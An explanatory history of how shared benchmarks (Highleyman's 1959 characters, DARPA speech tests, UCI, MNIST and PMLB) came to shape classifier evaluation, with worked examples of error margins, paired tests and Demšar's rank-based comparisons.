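# MNIST, ImageNet and PMLB: how shared benchmarks shaped evaluation in machine learning

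## How shared test data became the way to judge learning methods, 1959 to 1990

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn to do tasks from examples, without a programmer writing down the rules. Theory rarely predicts how well a method will do on real data, so researchers mostly find out by testing. To compare methods, they share benchmarks, which are tasks with fixed data and a fixed scoring rule. A paper that proposes a new method usually has to report the method's score on data that others have already used.

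Two of the best-known benchmarks are MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from the 1990s, and ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from 2009. The Penn Machine Learning Benchmark (PMLB) followed in 2017 with many data tables, most of them small. All three depend on a way of testing that researchers developed between 1959 and about 1990, at first with hand-printed letters on punch cards.

### Scoring a classifier on examples it has not seen

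Most of this testing concerns classifiers, which are models that assign each example to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a scanned character to one of the ten digits. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes one of the earliest, Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957. It read an image through a grid of 20 by 20 photosensors, multiplied each reading by a weight and added up the results. It then chose between two classes according to whether the total was positive or negative. The machine learned only by adjusting its weights after each mistake on a training example.

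A low error rate on the training examples is very weak evidence that a method will do well on new ones. The nearest-neighbour classifier stores every training example with its label and gives a new example the label of the stored one it most resembles. It makes no mistakes on its own training examples because it finds each of them in the store. On examples it had not stored, from a 1959 set of hand-printed letters and digits, it had an error rate of 47.5%.

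Researchers therefore use the holdout method. They split the labelled data into two parts, train the model on one (the training set) and run the finished model on the other (the test set). Test error is the share of test examples that the model gets wrong, and accuracy is the share it gets right. In their 1973 textbook, Richard Duda and Peter Hart recalled that early experimenters, who often had very few samples, had trained and tested on the same data. They also warned against a less obvious mistake, refining a classifier over many rounds against one test set.

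The test error estimates the expected error, which is the share of examples the model would get wrong in an endless supply of new examples of the same kind. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives three conditions that together justify this estimate. The test data must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them. The test examples must be drawn independently from the same source. There must also be enough of them.

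How many is enough follows from a short calculation. If the first two conditions hold, each test example behaves like a toss of a weighted coin that lands on "wrong" at the model's true error rate. The measured share of mistakes, p, then scatters around the true rate with a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of test examples. Going two standard deviations either way gives an interval that catches the true rate about 95% of the time:

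p ± 2·√(p(1 − p)/n)

A classifier that makes 100 mistakes on 10,000 test examples has a measured error of 1%. The standard error is the square root of 0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000, or about 0.1 percentage points. With a margin of two standard errors, the true error could plausibly lie between 0.8% and 1.2%, so a rival with 95 mistakes is not clearly better. With only 1,000 examples, the margin would be about 0.6 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples, so halving it takes four times as many. It accounts only for chance in which examples were drawn, not for wrong labels or differences between the test data and the data the model is later used on.

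Splitting a small dataset into training and test sets leaves little data for either. If a researcher holds out 30 of 150 examples, only 120 remain to learn from, and a test error based on 30 examples is very rough. Cross-validation makes better use of the same data. *How Good is my Learning Algorithm?* (Bayle, 2024) describes a version in which the researcher divides the data into k parts, called folds, and trains k models, each with a different fold left out. The researcher then tests each model on its left-out fold and averages the k test errors. With five folds of 30, each of the 150 examples is used for testing exactly once. The average varies less than the result of a single split, and Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2023) attribute the lasting popularity of cross-validation to how simply it improves on a single split.

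Cross-validation also uses each example to train the models tested on other folds, so the k test errors are not independent, and a margin of error computed as if they were can be much too narrow. It is also better at estimating how well a learning procedure does on datasets of a given kind than at estimating the error of one finished model. Benchmarks with plenty of data have generally kept to a single fixed split that everyone uses.

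### Highleyman's characters

In the late 1950s several American laboratories had ideas for reading handwriting by machine, and each had tested its idea on its own samples. Telephone operators wrote out a ticket for every long-distance call, clerks copied the tickets onto punch cards for billing, and Bell Telephone Laboratories wanted a machine to do the copying. Bill Highleyman, an engineer there, recalled in *Dr. Bill's Doctoral Thesis* (2017) that he built a scanner that turned each character into a 12 by 12 grid of ones and zeros. He chose twelve because a punch card has twelve rows.

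In 1959 Highleyman and his colleague Louis Kamentsky used a scanner to make a dataset for comparing recognition methods. It held 1,800 characters, with the 26 capital letters and ten digits each written by fifty people. The two then tested other people's methods on it, including one by Woody Bledsoe and Iben Browning, who had reported 78.4% accuracy on hand-printed characters. According to Orr and Kang's history of benchmarking, *AI as a Sport* (2024), Highleyman and Kamentsky rebuilt that method, ran it on their own data and got 19.6%.

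Bledsoe asked for the data, and Highleyman mailed the punch cards across the country to him at Sandia Labs. Bledsoe trained his program on characters from 40 writers and tested it on characters from the other ten. After tuning, it reached an accuracy of about 40%. The same method had now scored 78%, 20% and 40%, depending on whose characters it read and who had set it up. These figures could all have been reported honestly. Bledsoe's explanation was that Highleyman's dataset of 50 alphabets was too small, and he guessed that good performance might take 1,000.

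Other groups got copies, and for the first time their results lined up in a single column. These are the error rates that Hardt and Recht collected for the full set of letters and digits:

| Who or what read the characters | Error |
|---|---|
| Bledsoe's method, after tuning | about 60% |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier (Munson, Duda and Hart) | 47.5% |
| Chao Kong Chow's system, on Bledsoe's split | 41.7% |
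| Munson, Duda and Hart's best system | 31.7% |
| People, in an informal test | 15.7% |

Ten writers supplied only 360 test characters, so by the formula above, Chow's figure has a margin of error of about five points either way. The real uncertainty is larger because the 36 characters from each writer are not independent draws. Chow's 18-point lead over Bledsoe is still well outside that uncertainty, though a lead of three or four points would not have been. The last row shows that people misread about one character in six, so part of the remaining error comes from the coarse scans and the handwriting, and a better classifier would not remove it. Munson, Duda and Hart, of the Stanford Research Institute, asked for images of at least 20 by 20 pixels and for hundreds or even thousands of samples of each character.

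Highleyman also studied the statistics of such tests. His paper *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962) examines how good an estimate comes from the already popular procedure of designing a machine on one set of samples and testing it on another. Highleyman computed confidence intervals for results that others had published without any. He also concluded that an experimenter with a fixed number of samples should never use fewer for testing than for design. Bledsoe had used four times as many for training as for testing, and most benchmarks since have also favoured training. Hardt and Recht think Bledsoe may have been the first to apply a train-test split, but Highleyman remembered splitting his digits half and half for his dissertation at about the same time.

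In 1963 Highleyman offered the data to anyone who would pay for copying and postage. He called the set an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard" and said that a proper standard would need far more thought. He probably sent out fewer than twenty copies. His own digit reader had reached an accuracy of 73%, too low for billing, and Bell Labs had ended the project. He left the field. In 2021 Recht was still asking on Twitter for a surviving copy of the 1,800 characters, in a thread that the writer gwern preserved.

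The idea nearly disappeared, as the cards had. The US National Bureau of Standards took an interest in reference data for character recognition, and Greenough and McCabe (1975) wrote a report on it for the bureau. But benchmarks were dormant through the 1970s, according to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, until a funder revived them in the late 1980s.

### Speech recognition and the common task

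The funder was DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, which found it hard to trust the researchers it funded. In the 1960s it had given artificial intelligence laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions, and the results had fallen far short of the promises. John Pierce of Bell Labs had scathingly criticized speech recognition in particular as a field that attracted money by glamour and deceit. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, blames Pierce's criticism for the funding winter that followed in speech and language research.

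In 1986, Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, arranged for the laboratories in his speech programme to work on the same precisely defined task with the same data. The tests would be set and scored by an outside body, the National Bureau of Standards, which was renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. This arrangement later became known as the "common task framework". Funders could now judge progress from a score, without relying on the word of the researchers seeking funding.

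The rules took a few rounds to settle. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* set out a procedure that used both recorded speech and "live talkers" speaking to the machines. With live speech, no two systems receive exactly the same input. For the June 1988 round, Pallett described a test that used only recorded speech. Every system got the same selection of recordings, whether or not its makers had tuned it to particular voices, and one standard procedure compared its output with the correct words.

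Hardly anyone liked the idea at first. Officials at other agencies objected that measuring a hopeless project would not make it less hopeless, and researchers complained that it was like "being in first grade again". But researchers who had resented two tests a year began to run their own several times a day, because automatic scoring on held-out recordings showed them at once whether a change had helped. Church holds that no other sort of programme could have been funded at the time, at least in America, but he was writing a tribute to Wayne, and the claim cannot be tested. Some laboratories joined the tests without any DARPA money, which is decent evidence that researchers as well as funders got something out of them.

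The programme also paid for TIMIT, a dataset that researchers kept using after the programme ended. It is named after Texas Instruments and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A prototype came out on CD-ROM in December 1988 and an improved version in October 1990. TIMIT holds about five hours of speech from 630 speakers, who each read ten sentences. The makers sorted the speakers into eight American dialect groups, including one for people who had moved around. They also released the data already divided into training and test sets, so a group that used it years later could still compare its error with everyone else's.

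A fixed split does not change who is in the data. Most of TIMIT's 630 speakers worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men, and 578 were white. Under Freiesleben and Zezulka's second condition, an error rate on TIMIT estimates the error for other people like these speakers. The textbook chapter *Datasets* describes it as unsurprising that early speech recognisers did worse for some groups than for others.

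### The UCI repository

While DARPA was organising speech research, David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), started a similar effort for the rest of machine learning on his own initiative. He was working on nearest-neighbour methods and needed data to compare them with decision trees, which classify an example by a series of simple questions and which Ross Quinlan had made popular. He later said he had found it ridiculous that the field had no service providing datasets, so he began to collect them and in 1987 put them online for anyone to download.

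Aha kept Quinlan's simple format, a table with one row per case and one column per attribute. The repository's most popular dataset, Iris, lists four measurements for each of 150 flowers, and the task is to tell which of three species a flower belongs to. Most of the datasets have a few hundred or a few thousand rows, a size at which cross-validation is worthwhile. Pat Langley, a machine-learning researcher of the same period, recalled that people took up the repository quickly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones on the same tasks. Its datasets covered many subjects, though UCI had no scheduled tests and no referee. A method that did well on flowers, medical records and credit applications had some claim to be useful in general, but by the mid-1990s critics were complaining about the papers this encouraged.

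### What sharing guards against

Before these collections existed, researchers sometimes tested new methods on data they had made themselves. Rosenblatt tested the Perceptron on artificial versions of two letters, E and X, which he rotated and shifted to get more examples. Artificial data were a legitimate tool, and as late as 1988 Langley still recommended them for finding out why a method works. But a researcher who makes the data can, even unintentionally, make data that suit the method. Measurements that a botanist took for other purposes, like those in Iris, avoid this problem.

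Even with real data, an author can choose a dataset that favours their method. *Datasets* notes that a prominent benchmark also guards against this, since the author did not pick it and readers know how other methods performed on it. The protection is strongest where a field has one agreed test, as DARPA's speech groups had. It is weaker with a large repository, where an author can try twenty datasets and report only the eight with good results.

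Shared test data helped the field most by making results comparable. Bledsoe's 78.4% and Highleyman's 19.6% were measured on different characters, so the gap between them could have been due to the handwriting, the scanner, the number of samples or a fault in the rebuilt program, and argument could not have settled which. Chow's 41.7% and Bledsoe's 60% were measured on the same 360 characters, written by ten people, so any flaw in those characters affected both results.

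## MNIST: one set of digits for comparing every classifier, from 1994

MNIST is a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the task is to identify the digit in each one. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges of AT&T Bell Laboratories assembled it in 1994 from characters that NIST had collected, and the name is short for "modified NIST". The test set has 10,000 digits, so a good classifier's measured error rate has a margin of about 0.2 percentage points, compared with about five points on Highleyman's characters.

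*Learning Algorithms for Classification* (LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995) describes two datasets of its own that the laboratory had already tried. The first held 1,200 digits written by twelve cooperative friends, and it was too easy, as classifiers soon exceeded 99% accuracy. The second held digits that a machine had cut from handwritten ZIP codes, including 2,007 for testing, of which the cutting had mangled about 2%. At an error of 3%, or 60 mistakes, the interval formula also gives a margin of about 0.8 points either way, which is too wide to separate methods that differ by less. The US Postal Service had asked the laboratory not to pass the digits on, so other groups received the uncut ZIP codes and separated the digits themselves, often by hand. Their results were therefore not comparable.

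### Census workers and students

The Census Bureau had heard for almost three decades that machines would soon read handwriting. In the late 1980s it asked NIST to help check that claim, and in 1992 the two held a contest. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports it in detail. Entrants received a disc of more than 300,000 characters for training and later a second disc for the test. The training characters came from 2,100 of the bureau's field workers, while the test characters came from 500 high-school students who had filled out forms as a short class exercise.

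Twenty-six organisations sent in results. About half the systems read more than 95% of the test digits correctly. Many entrants had measured error rates below 1% on training digits they had held back, and according to LeCun and colleagues they were distressed by how much worse they did on the test.

NIST then measured the difference between the two groups of writers. Its staff trained a nearest-neighbour type of classifier on 450 writers from one group and tested it on writers from the same group and from the other:

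| Training digits | Error on census workers' digits | Error on students' digits |
|---|---|---|
| Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

A classifier trained on census workers' digits made four times as many mistakes on students' digits. One trained on students' digits did about equally well on both, which suggests that the students' writing was more varied and included most of the ways the census workers wrote. For instance, the students more often crossed their sevens in the European way. When Kodak added crossed sevens to its training data and changed nothing else, its test error fell from 4.7% to 4.1%.

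Differences between the writers may not explain the whole gap. NIST had used an older program to cut the characters out of the census forms, and it isolated 9% fewer of them, mostly because it could not separate digits that touched. Some of the census workers' worst writing may never have reached the training disc. The pattern was also different for capital letters, where training on either group's writing prepared a system poorly for the other's. Wilkinson and colleagues left the cause open and told prospective buyers to test any system on their own data.

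### How the three researchers built MNIST

This difference between training and test data, called a distribution shift, caused a particular problem for the Bell Labs group. Most of their methods involved adjusting a classifier's capacity, roughly its number of free parameters, to the amount and complexity of the training data. A capacity that suits neat census digits may not suit the students' digits, so the group could not use these methods properly on NIST's split and decided to mix the two sources.

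The researchers first split the students, putting 250 in the training set and 250 in the test set, so that nobody's writing was in both. This gave each set nearly 30,000 digits, and they added digits from census workers to bring each to 60,000. NIST's images were pure black and white, 128 pixels square. They shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels without changing its proportions, which produced grey pixels along the edges, and then centred it by its centre of mass in a frame of 28 by 28 pixels. Finally they cut the test set to 10,000 images, half from students and half from census workers, possibly because the computers of the time were slow with more. The other 50,000 were lost until Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them in *Cold Case*.

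Yadav and Bottou had to work out the processing by trial and error, because the published description left out many steps, and they found some oddities. Only 48 census workers wrote their half of the test set, so the 10,000 digits come from fewer than 300 people and, as with Highleyman's characters, the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than the formula gives. The census workers' half is also so clean that it adds little to any classifier's error, so a classifier with an overall error of 1% probably gets close to 2% of the students' digits wrong. A rounding mistake also left the average digit half a pixel off centre, and a classifier trained on correctly centred digits does substantially worse on the official test set.

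Because the training and test sets both included both groups of writers, a researcher could tune a classifier on held-back training digits and expect a similar error on the test set. Differences in score then depended more on the learning method and less on whether someone had anticipated variations such as crossed sevens. But the mixing also meant that an MNIST score doesn't show how a classifier would do on writers unlike those it was trained on, which had been the contest's most practical finding. NIST's own classifier had an error rate of 1.7% on similar writers and 6.8% on different ones.

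### The leaderboard of 1999

The first paper to use the new set was Bottou, Cortes and colleagues (1994), in *Comparison of classifier methods*. LeCun then put the data on his website with a table of results, and *Datasets* reproduces the table as it stood in February 1999. These are some of its rows, with the margins that the interval formula gives for 10,000 test digits:

| Method | Test error | Margin (points) |
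|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12.0% | ±0.65 |
| Nearest neighbours | 5.0% | ±0.44 |
| Neural network, 300 hidden units | 4.7% | ±0.42 |
| Support vector machine, degree 4 | 1.1% | ±0.21 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% | ±0.19 |
| LeNet-5, with distortions | 0.8% | ±0.18 |
| Virtual support vector machine, with distortions | 0.8% | ±0.18 |
| Boosted LeNet-4, with distortions | 0.7% | ±0.17 |

The linear classifier adds up weighted pixels, as Rosenblatt's Perceptron did, but it has a separate set of weights for each of the ten digits and picks the digit with the highest total. The nearest-neighbour method stores all 60,000 training images. A neural network passes the pixels through one or more layers of simple units. Each unit adds up weighted inputs and applies a curved function to the sum, and training adjusts all the weights together.

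LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 are convolutional networks, a kind of neural network designed for images. Their first layers apply the same small grid of weights at every position, so a detector for a feature such as a vertical stroke works anywhere in the image. Other layers average neighbouring outputs, so small shifts matter less. Boosted LeNet-4 combines three LeNet-4 networks. The second was trained on a set of digits, half of which the first had misclassified, and the third on digits where the first two disagreed.

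A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. In the degree-4 version, the boundary can depend on products of up to four pixels, and there is one machine for each digit. "Distortions" means the researchers added shifted, stretched or slanted copies of the training digits. The "virtual" support vector machine also learned from altered copies.

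The drops in error rate in the table from 12% to 5%, and from there to about 1%, are far larger than the margins of error. Nearest neighbours and the plain network are too close to rank. Further down, the intervals for the support vector machine (about 0.9% to 1.3%) and LeNet-5 with distortions (about 0.6% to 1.0%) overlap.

Overlapping intervals do not make a difference unreal, though, because both methods read the same 10,000 digits. Yadav and Bottou explain how to use this. Digits that both classifiers get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Let a be the number that only the first gets wrong and b the number that only the second gets wrong. The first is worse, with about 95% confidence, if

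a − b ≥ 1.7·√(a + b)

The support vector machine made about 110 mistakes and LeNet-5 with distortions about 80. In the least favourable case they had no mistakes in common, so a + b is 190 and the right-hand side of the formula is about 23, which the difference of 30 still passes. Boosted LeNet-4 made only ten fewer mistakes than LeNet-5, and by the same formula its lead passes only if the two shared at least 58 mistakes. The table does not give the number of shared mistakes, so first place in 1999 was uncertain.

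### Neural networks and support vector machines

LeNet-5's lead over the degree-4 support vector machine was real, but the digits had been prepared differently for each. LeNet-5 trained with distorted digits, while the support vector machine used digits that the researchers had first straightened. Without the distortions, LeNet-5 made about 95 mistakes to the support vector machine's 110, a gap that may or may not pass the paired test. When both methods trained with altered copies of the digits, each had an error rate of 0.8%.

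In *The MNIST Database*, the web page that accompanies the data, LeCun, Cortes and Burges note that support vector machines and nearest neighbours do better when digits are centred by their outline rather than by their centre of mass. Burges and Cortes had used the outline in their own experiments, but the version people downloaded was LeCun's, which used the centre of mass.

The tie was more impressive for the support vector machine than it looks. A convolutional network has built-in knowledge about pictures, such as the fact that neighbouring pixels belong together. The basic support vector machine has none, and LeCun and colleagues pointed out that it would do just as well if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. But it was slower and needed more memory to run. In their 1995 measurements, on a workstation of the time, it took about two seconds to read a digit and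 needed 11 megabytes of memory, while LeNet-5 took 0.04 seconds and needed about a quarter of a megabyte. LeNet-5 did take longer to train, at twenty days compared with ten for the support vector machine. The website's table listed only errors, so it didn't show the fiftyfold difference in reading speed.

MNIST gave neural networks a public record of good results that anyone could check, but it may also have harmed their standing. One reason given for the decline of interest in neural networks in the 1990s is that support vector machines did nearly as well without a specially designed structure. The scores are consistent with that explanation but can't establish why researchers lost interest, and cost, theory and fashion may also have contributed.

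A support vector machine later took the lead with an error of 0.56% in 2002, followed by a convolutional network with 0.4% in 2003. Much of the progress came from how researchers treated the images, regardless of the classifier. In the web page's later table, a plain network with 800 hidden units has an error of 1.6% when trained on the original digits, 1.1% when simple shifts and slants are added, and 0.7% with rubber-like "elastic" distortions, the same as boosted LeNet-4. The error for nearest neighbours fell from 5.0% to 0.52% by 2007, once researchers used a similarity measure that allowed for bent strokes. By then, three very different families of methods had error rates within about 0.2 percentage points of one another.

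So MNIST was good evidence that a linear classifier is too simple for handwriting, and that classifiers do better when they are designed or trained to ignore irrelevant changes to an image. It gave little indication of which family of classifier would work best on harder problems. LeCun and colleagues had predicted in 1995 that the advantage of neural networks would grow as training databases did, but a benchmark with a fixed 60,000 training digits could not test that prediction.

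### Saturation and the replacements

A plain six-layer network trained on a graphics processor reduced the error to 0.35% in 2010, and a committee of 35 convolutional networks reached 0.23% in 2012. Freiesleben and Zezulka say current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy and call the benchmark essentially solved. *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (2026) gives the best published accuracy as 99.91%, also from a group of convolutional networks.

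Those two accuracies correspond to 13 and 9 mistakes. By the paired formula, the difference is statistically significant only if the better system made no mistake that the other avoided. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates the best methods. A new record may depend on a few digits that hardly anyone could read.

Comparisons with people are even less reliable. *On Linear Separability* compares the record with a human error of about 0.2%, a figure that goes back at least to the 1995 paper, where LeCun and colleagues call it their estimate and describe no experiment. NIST did run an experiment for its contest, in which a person read 10,000 of the students' digits at about two a second and got 1.57% wrong. If people hardly ever misread the census workers' digits, the error rate on MNIST's mixture of the two groups would be roughly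 0.8%. A slower reader would surely do better. The best programs beat both 0.2% and 0.8%, but by very different margins.

Researchers responded with harder datasets in the same format, so that a program written for MNIST could run on them with little change. Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, lists several. EMNIST (2017) adds letters, Fashion-MNIST (2017) replaces the digits with articles of clothing, and Kuzushiji-MNIST (2018) replaces them with Japanese characters. These datasets made good and mediocre methods somewhat easier to tell apart, but they kept MNIST's main simplification, that every image holds one item, already cut out.

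Wagstaff's own test returned to the original purpose of reading whole numbers. Yadav and Bottou's work had made it possible to look up who wrote each digit, so Wagstaff could assemble 10,000 five-digit ZIP codes, each in one person's handwriting. A convolutional network with an error of 0.83% on single MNIST digits got 2.99% of the ZIP codes wrong. About half of the wrong answers were other valid ZIP codes, so a sorting machine would not flag them as errors.

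If the network's mistakes had been independent and equally likely on every digit, the expected error would have been 1 − (1 − 0.0083)⁵, or 4.1%. Wagstaff found a similar gap for a support vector machine and suggests that the different mix of digits in ZIP codes contributes to it. The writers probably contribute too, because MNIST had already used all 500 students, so everyone Wagstaff added was a census worker.

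Wagstaff also mapped the errors by region. The network was better than a support vector machine overall but five percentage points worse in an area of Colorado and Wyoming, so the choice of classifier could determine whose mail is misdirected. That result needs a larger test, because ten thousand codes spread over nearly a hundred areas leave about a hundred for each, and a five-point gap is then about five codes.

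### What researchers still use it for

MNIST is still widely used, though seldom to set records. It is a standard first exercise, and *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) introduces it as the "Hello World" of the subject, after the one-line program that beginners write in a new programming language. The dataset is small and needs almost no preparation, and a student can see from a picture whether the answer is right.

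MNIST also works as a quick check that a new design can learn at all, because a failure is easy to notice on a familiar dataset. *Initialization of a Polyharmonic Cascade, Launch and Testing* (2025) uses it to test whether the same training procedure works on very differently shaped versions of an unusual architecture, and states that the aim was not to come near the best results.

Claims of small improvements are harder to interpret. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) reports slightly higher accuracy than simple convolutional networks on image datasets that include MNIST. Many ordinary convolutional networks now have error rates below 0.5% on MNIST, so a slight advantage might amount to a few digits.

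Some researchers use the digits because the right answer is beyond dispute. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proposes a statistical test, meant for intellectual property law, of whether one body of machine-generated works is distinct from another. It validates the test on MNIST first because people could argue about the correct verdict for real works, but nobody doubts that images of threes and images of eights are different populations. *On Linear Separability* studies whether flat boundaries could divide MNIST's ten digits without error. Most people in the field had assumed not, but few had examined the question thoroughly. PMLB also includes MNIST among its many tables.

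Researchers can still use the old leaderboard to see where a weak method ranks. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) presents a general-purpose learning method that scores 91% to 92% on MNIST without tuning, which places it between the linear classifier and the nearest-neighbour method of 1999. With some manual tuning, it scores 96% to 97%.

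## Comparing methods over many small datasets, 1993 to 2014

Testing on MNIST can show quite precisely which classifier recognizes its digits best, but it provides only one observation about which is best in general. Ten thousand more test digits would narrow the margin of error on MNIST without showing how the classifiers perform on medical records or credit applications. To claim that one method is generally better than another, a researcher has to compare them on many datasets, and the sample size is then the number of datasets.

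Theory alone can't show which method is best. David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem of 1996 shows that, averaged over every possible way of labelling a set of examples, all methods do equally well on examples they have not seen. A method can therefore be better only on particular kinds of problem, so researchers needed a sample of the problems people actually have. The most convenient one was the UCI repository.

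### One-rule classifiers and StatLog

An early comparison of this kind, *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993), was awkward for the field. It tested a program called 1R, which classifies each case by a single column of the table. For each column, 1R makes a rule that predicts the most common class at each value, after dividing any measurements into intervals. It then keeps the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data.

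Holte compared 1R with C4.5, Ross Quinlan's decision-tree program, on 14 UCI datasets and altered versions of two of them. He trained both programs on a random two-thirds of the rows, tested them on the rest, and averaged the accuracy over 25 such splits. These are seven of the sixteen results:

| Dataset | Always guessing the most common class | 1R | C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 33.3% | 93.5% | 93.8% |
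| Heart disease | 54.5% | 73.4% | 73.6% |
| Votes in Congress | 61.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Breast cancer | 70.3% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Mushrooms | 51.8% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Soybean diseases | 36.2% | 81.0% | 97.5% |
| Chess endgames | 52.2% | 67.6% | 99.2% |

Whether decision trees seemed worth the effort depended on the dataset, since they had little advantage over 1R on the irises but a large one on the chess endgames. Over all sixteen datasets, 1R was on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4.5, but chess and soybeans account for more than half of that gap. On the other fourteen, the average gap was 3.1 points. C4.5's trees were also fairly simple in practice, using an average of only 2.3 columns to classify a case.

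Either real problems are often simple, or the repository had collected simple ones. Holte reviewed what was known about each dataset's origin. He judged that nine were, or very probably were, faithful to problems that arise in practice, and he found no published information on five. He thought machine-learning researchers had probably engineered the remaining two, chess and soybeans, to make learning easy. A chess expert had designed the chess columns for an earlier tree-learning program. 1R therefore did worst on chess and soybeans, the two least natural datasets. Holte concluded that very simple rules would do well on a common class of real problems, though not on known hard ones such as predicting a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence.

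In 1994, the European StatLog project published a broader comparison of about twenty methods from statistics, machine learning and neural networks on about twenty datasets, many of them from industry, finance and medicine. The best method depended on the dataset, and the researchers went on to look for measurable properties of a dataset that would predict which method would suit it. The UCI repository later added several of the StatLog datasets.

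### Differences that arise by chance

Steven Salzberg warned in 1997 that comparing many methods on many datasets also gives a researcher many chances to find a difference that isn't there. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one as large less than 5% of the time, so about one in twenty comparisons between equally good methods will appear significant. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, gives the example of a paper that compares seven methods in all 21 pairs. If the methods were equally good, about one pair would still appear to differ. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%.

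Salzberg described the standard remedy of Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 21 tests, each would have to pass at 0.05/21, or about 0.24%. Salzberg acknowledged that this is very strict, so it misses many real differences. It also covers only the tests that the researcher knows about. If a hundred groups each try a worthless idea on the same UCI datasets, about five will get a significant result, and those five are the most likely to publish.

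Demšar reviewed papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning from 1999 to 2003 to see how researchers handled this in practice. Of these, 174 compared classifiers. In most years, between a quarter and a half of those papers used any statistical procedure for the overall comparison. Most of those that did ran a series of tests on pairs of methods, and only a few papers a year corrected for the number of tests.

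Some authors averaged accuracy over all the datasets, which lets one extreme result dominate, as the chess result did for Holte. Others counted the datasets on which each method won but ignored any win that was not significant by itself. Demšar objected with an imaginary case in which method A beats method B on all of a thousand datasets, each time by too little to be significant. Chance could explain any one of those wins, but it is very unlikely to explain all of them.

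Counting every win gives a valid test for comparing two methods. If they were equally good, each would win on about half the datasets. With 16 datasets, a method must win on at least 12 to be significantly better at the 5% level. C4.5 beat 1R on all 16, so its advantage was significant, though small on most of them. Demšar preferred the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also gives more weight to larger differences and so detects more real differences between methods.

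### Demšar's procedure for three or more methods

To compare more than two methods, Demšar recommended a procedure based on ranks. Suppose a researcher tests methods A, B and C on ten datasets. On each dataset, the most accurate method gets rank 1, the next rank 2 and the worst rank 3, and tied methods each get the average of their ranks. The researcher then averages each method's ranks and gets, say, 1.4 for A, 2.0 for B and 2.6 for C. If the methods were equally good, all three averages would be close to 2.

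The Friedman test checks whether the averages are further apart than chance would explain. With k methods, N datasets and average ranks R₁ to Rₖ, the test statistic is

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) · [R₁² + … + Rₖ² − k(k + 1)²/4]

The squared ranks add up to 1.96 + 4.00 + 6.76 = 12.72. Subtracting 3 × 16 / 4 = 12 leaves 0.72. The factor in front is 120/12 = 10, so the statistic is 7.2. For three methods on ten datasets, anything above about 6.2 is significant at the 5% level. The researcher can conclude that the methods are not all equally good, but cannot yet tell which of them differ.

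The next step is to calculate the critical difference, the smallest gap between two average ranks that counts as significant:

CD = q · √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

The value of q comes from a table and accounts for the number of pairs being compared. For three methods it is 2.343, so the critical difference is 2.343 × √(12/60), or about 1.05. A and C are 1.2 apart, so A is significantly better than C. B is only 0.6 from each of them, which is below the critical difference. B can't be equal to both, since A and C differ, so Demšar advises saying that the data are not sufficient to place B.

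Ten or fifteen datasets are often too few to show which method is better. Demšar's example compares four versions of C4.5, with different settings tuned, on 14 UCI datasets. The Friedman test found a difference among the versions, but the average ranks of the best and worst were only 1.18 apart, less than the critical difference of 1.25. If the researcher had decided in advance to compare only the three tuned versions with the untuned one, the test would have had to allow for three comparisons instead of six. The critical difference would then fall to 1.16, and the best version would be significantly better than the untuned one. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*, described more powerful tests for comparing every pair.

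More datasets also make it easier to tell methods apart. With the 165 in PMLB, the critical difference for three methods would be 2.343 × √(12/990), or about 0.26, and the same average ranks would show a significant difference between every pair of A, B and C. But the formula assumes that the datasets are independent. *PMLB* (Olson, La Cava and colleagues, 2017) found that some datasets with a common origin, such as two on wine quality, favoured the same methods. If the 165 datasets carried only as much information as 80 independent ones, the critical difference would be about 0.37.

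Ranks ignore the size of a win. C4.5's leads of 0.3 points on irises and 31.6 points on chess each count as one place. A significant difference in rank shows that one method usually beats another, but readers still need the accuracies to judge whether the difference is large enough to matter. Many papers now use Demšar's tests, but authors still overclaim. Oh (2026), in *Position*, found first-place claims based on little more than a higher average score.

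### Whether small gains survive in use

David Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London who had worked on credit scoring, doubted that the small gains mattered even where they were real. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), he argued that simple methods pick up the large patterns in a dataset, leaving less for each later refinement to gain. Once a classifier is in use, other uncertainties can outweigh those later gains. For example, a lender's new applicants may differ from the past customers in its training data, or the definition of a bad customer may change. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, though turning away a good customer rarely costs a lender the same as accepting a bad one.

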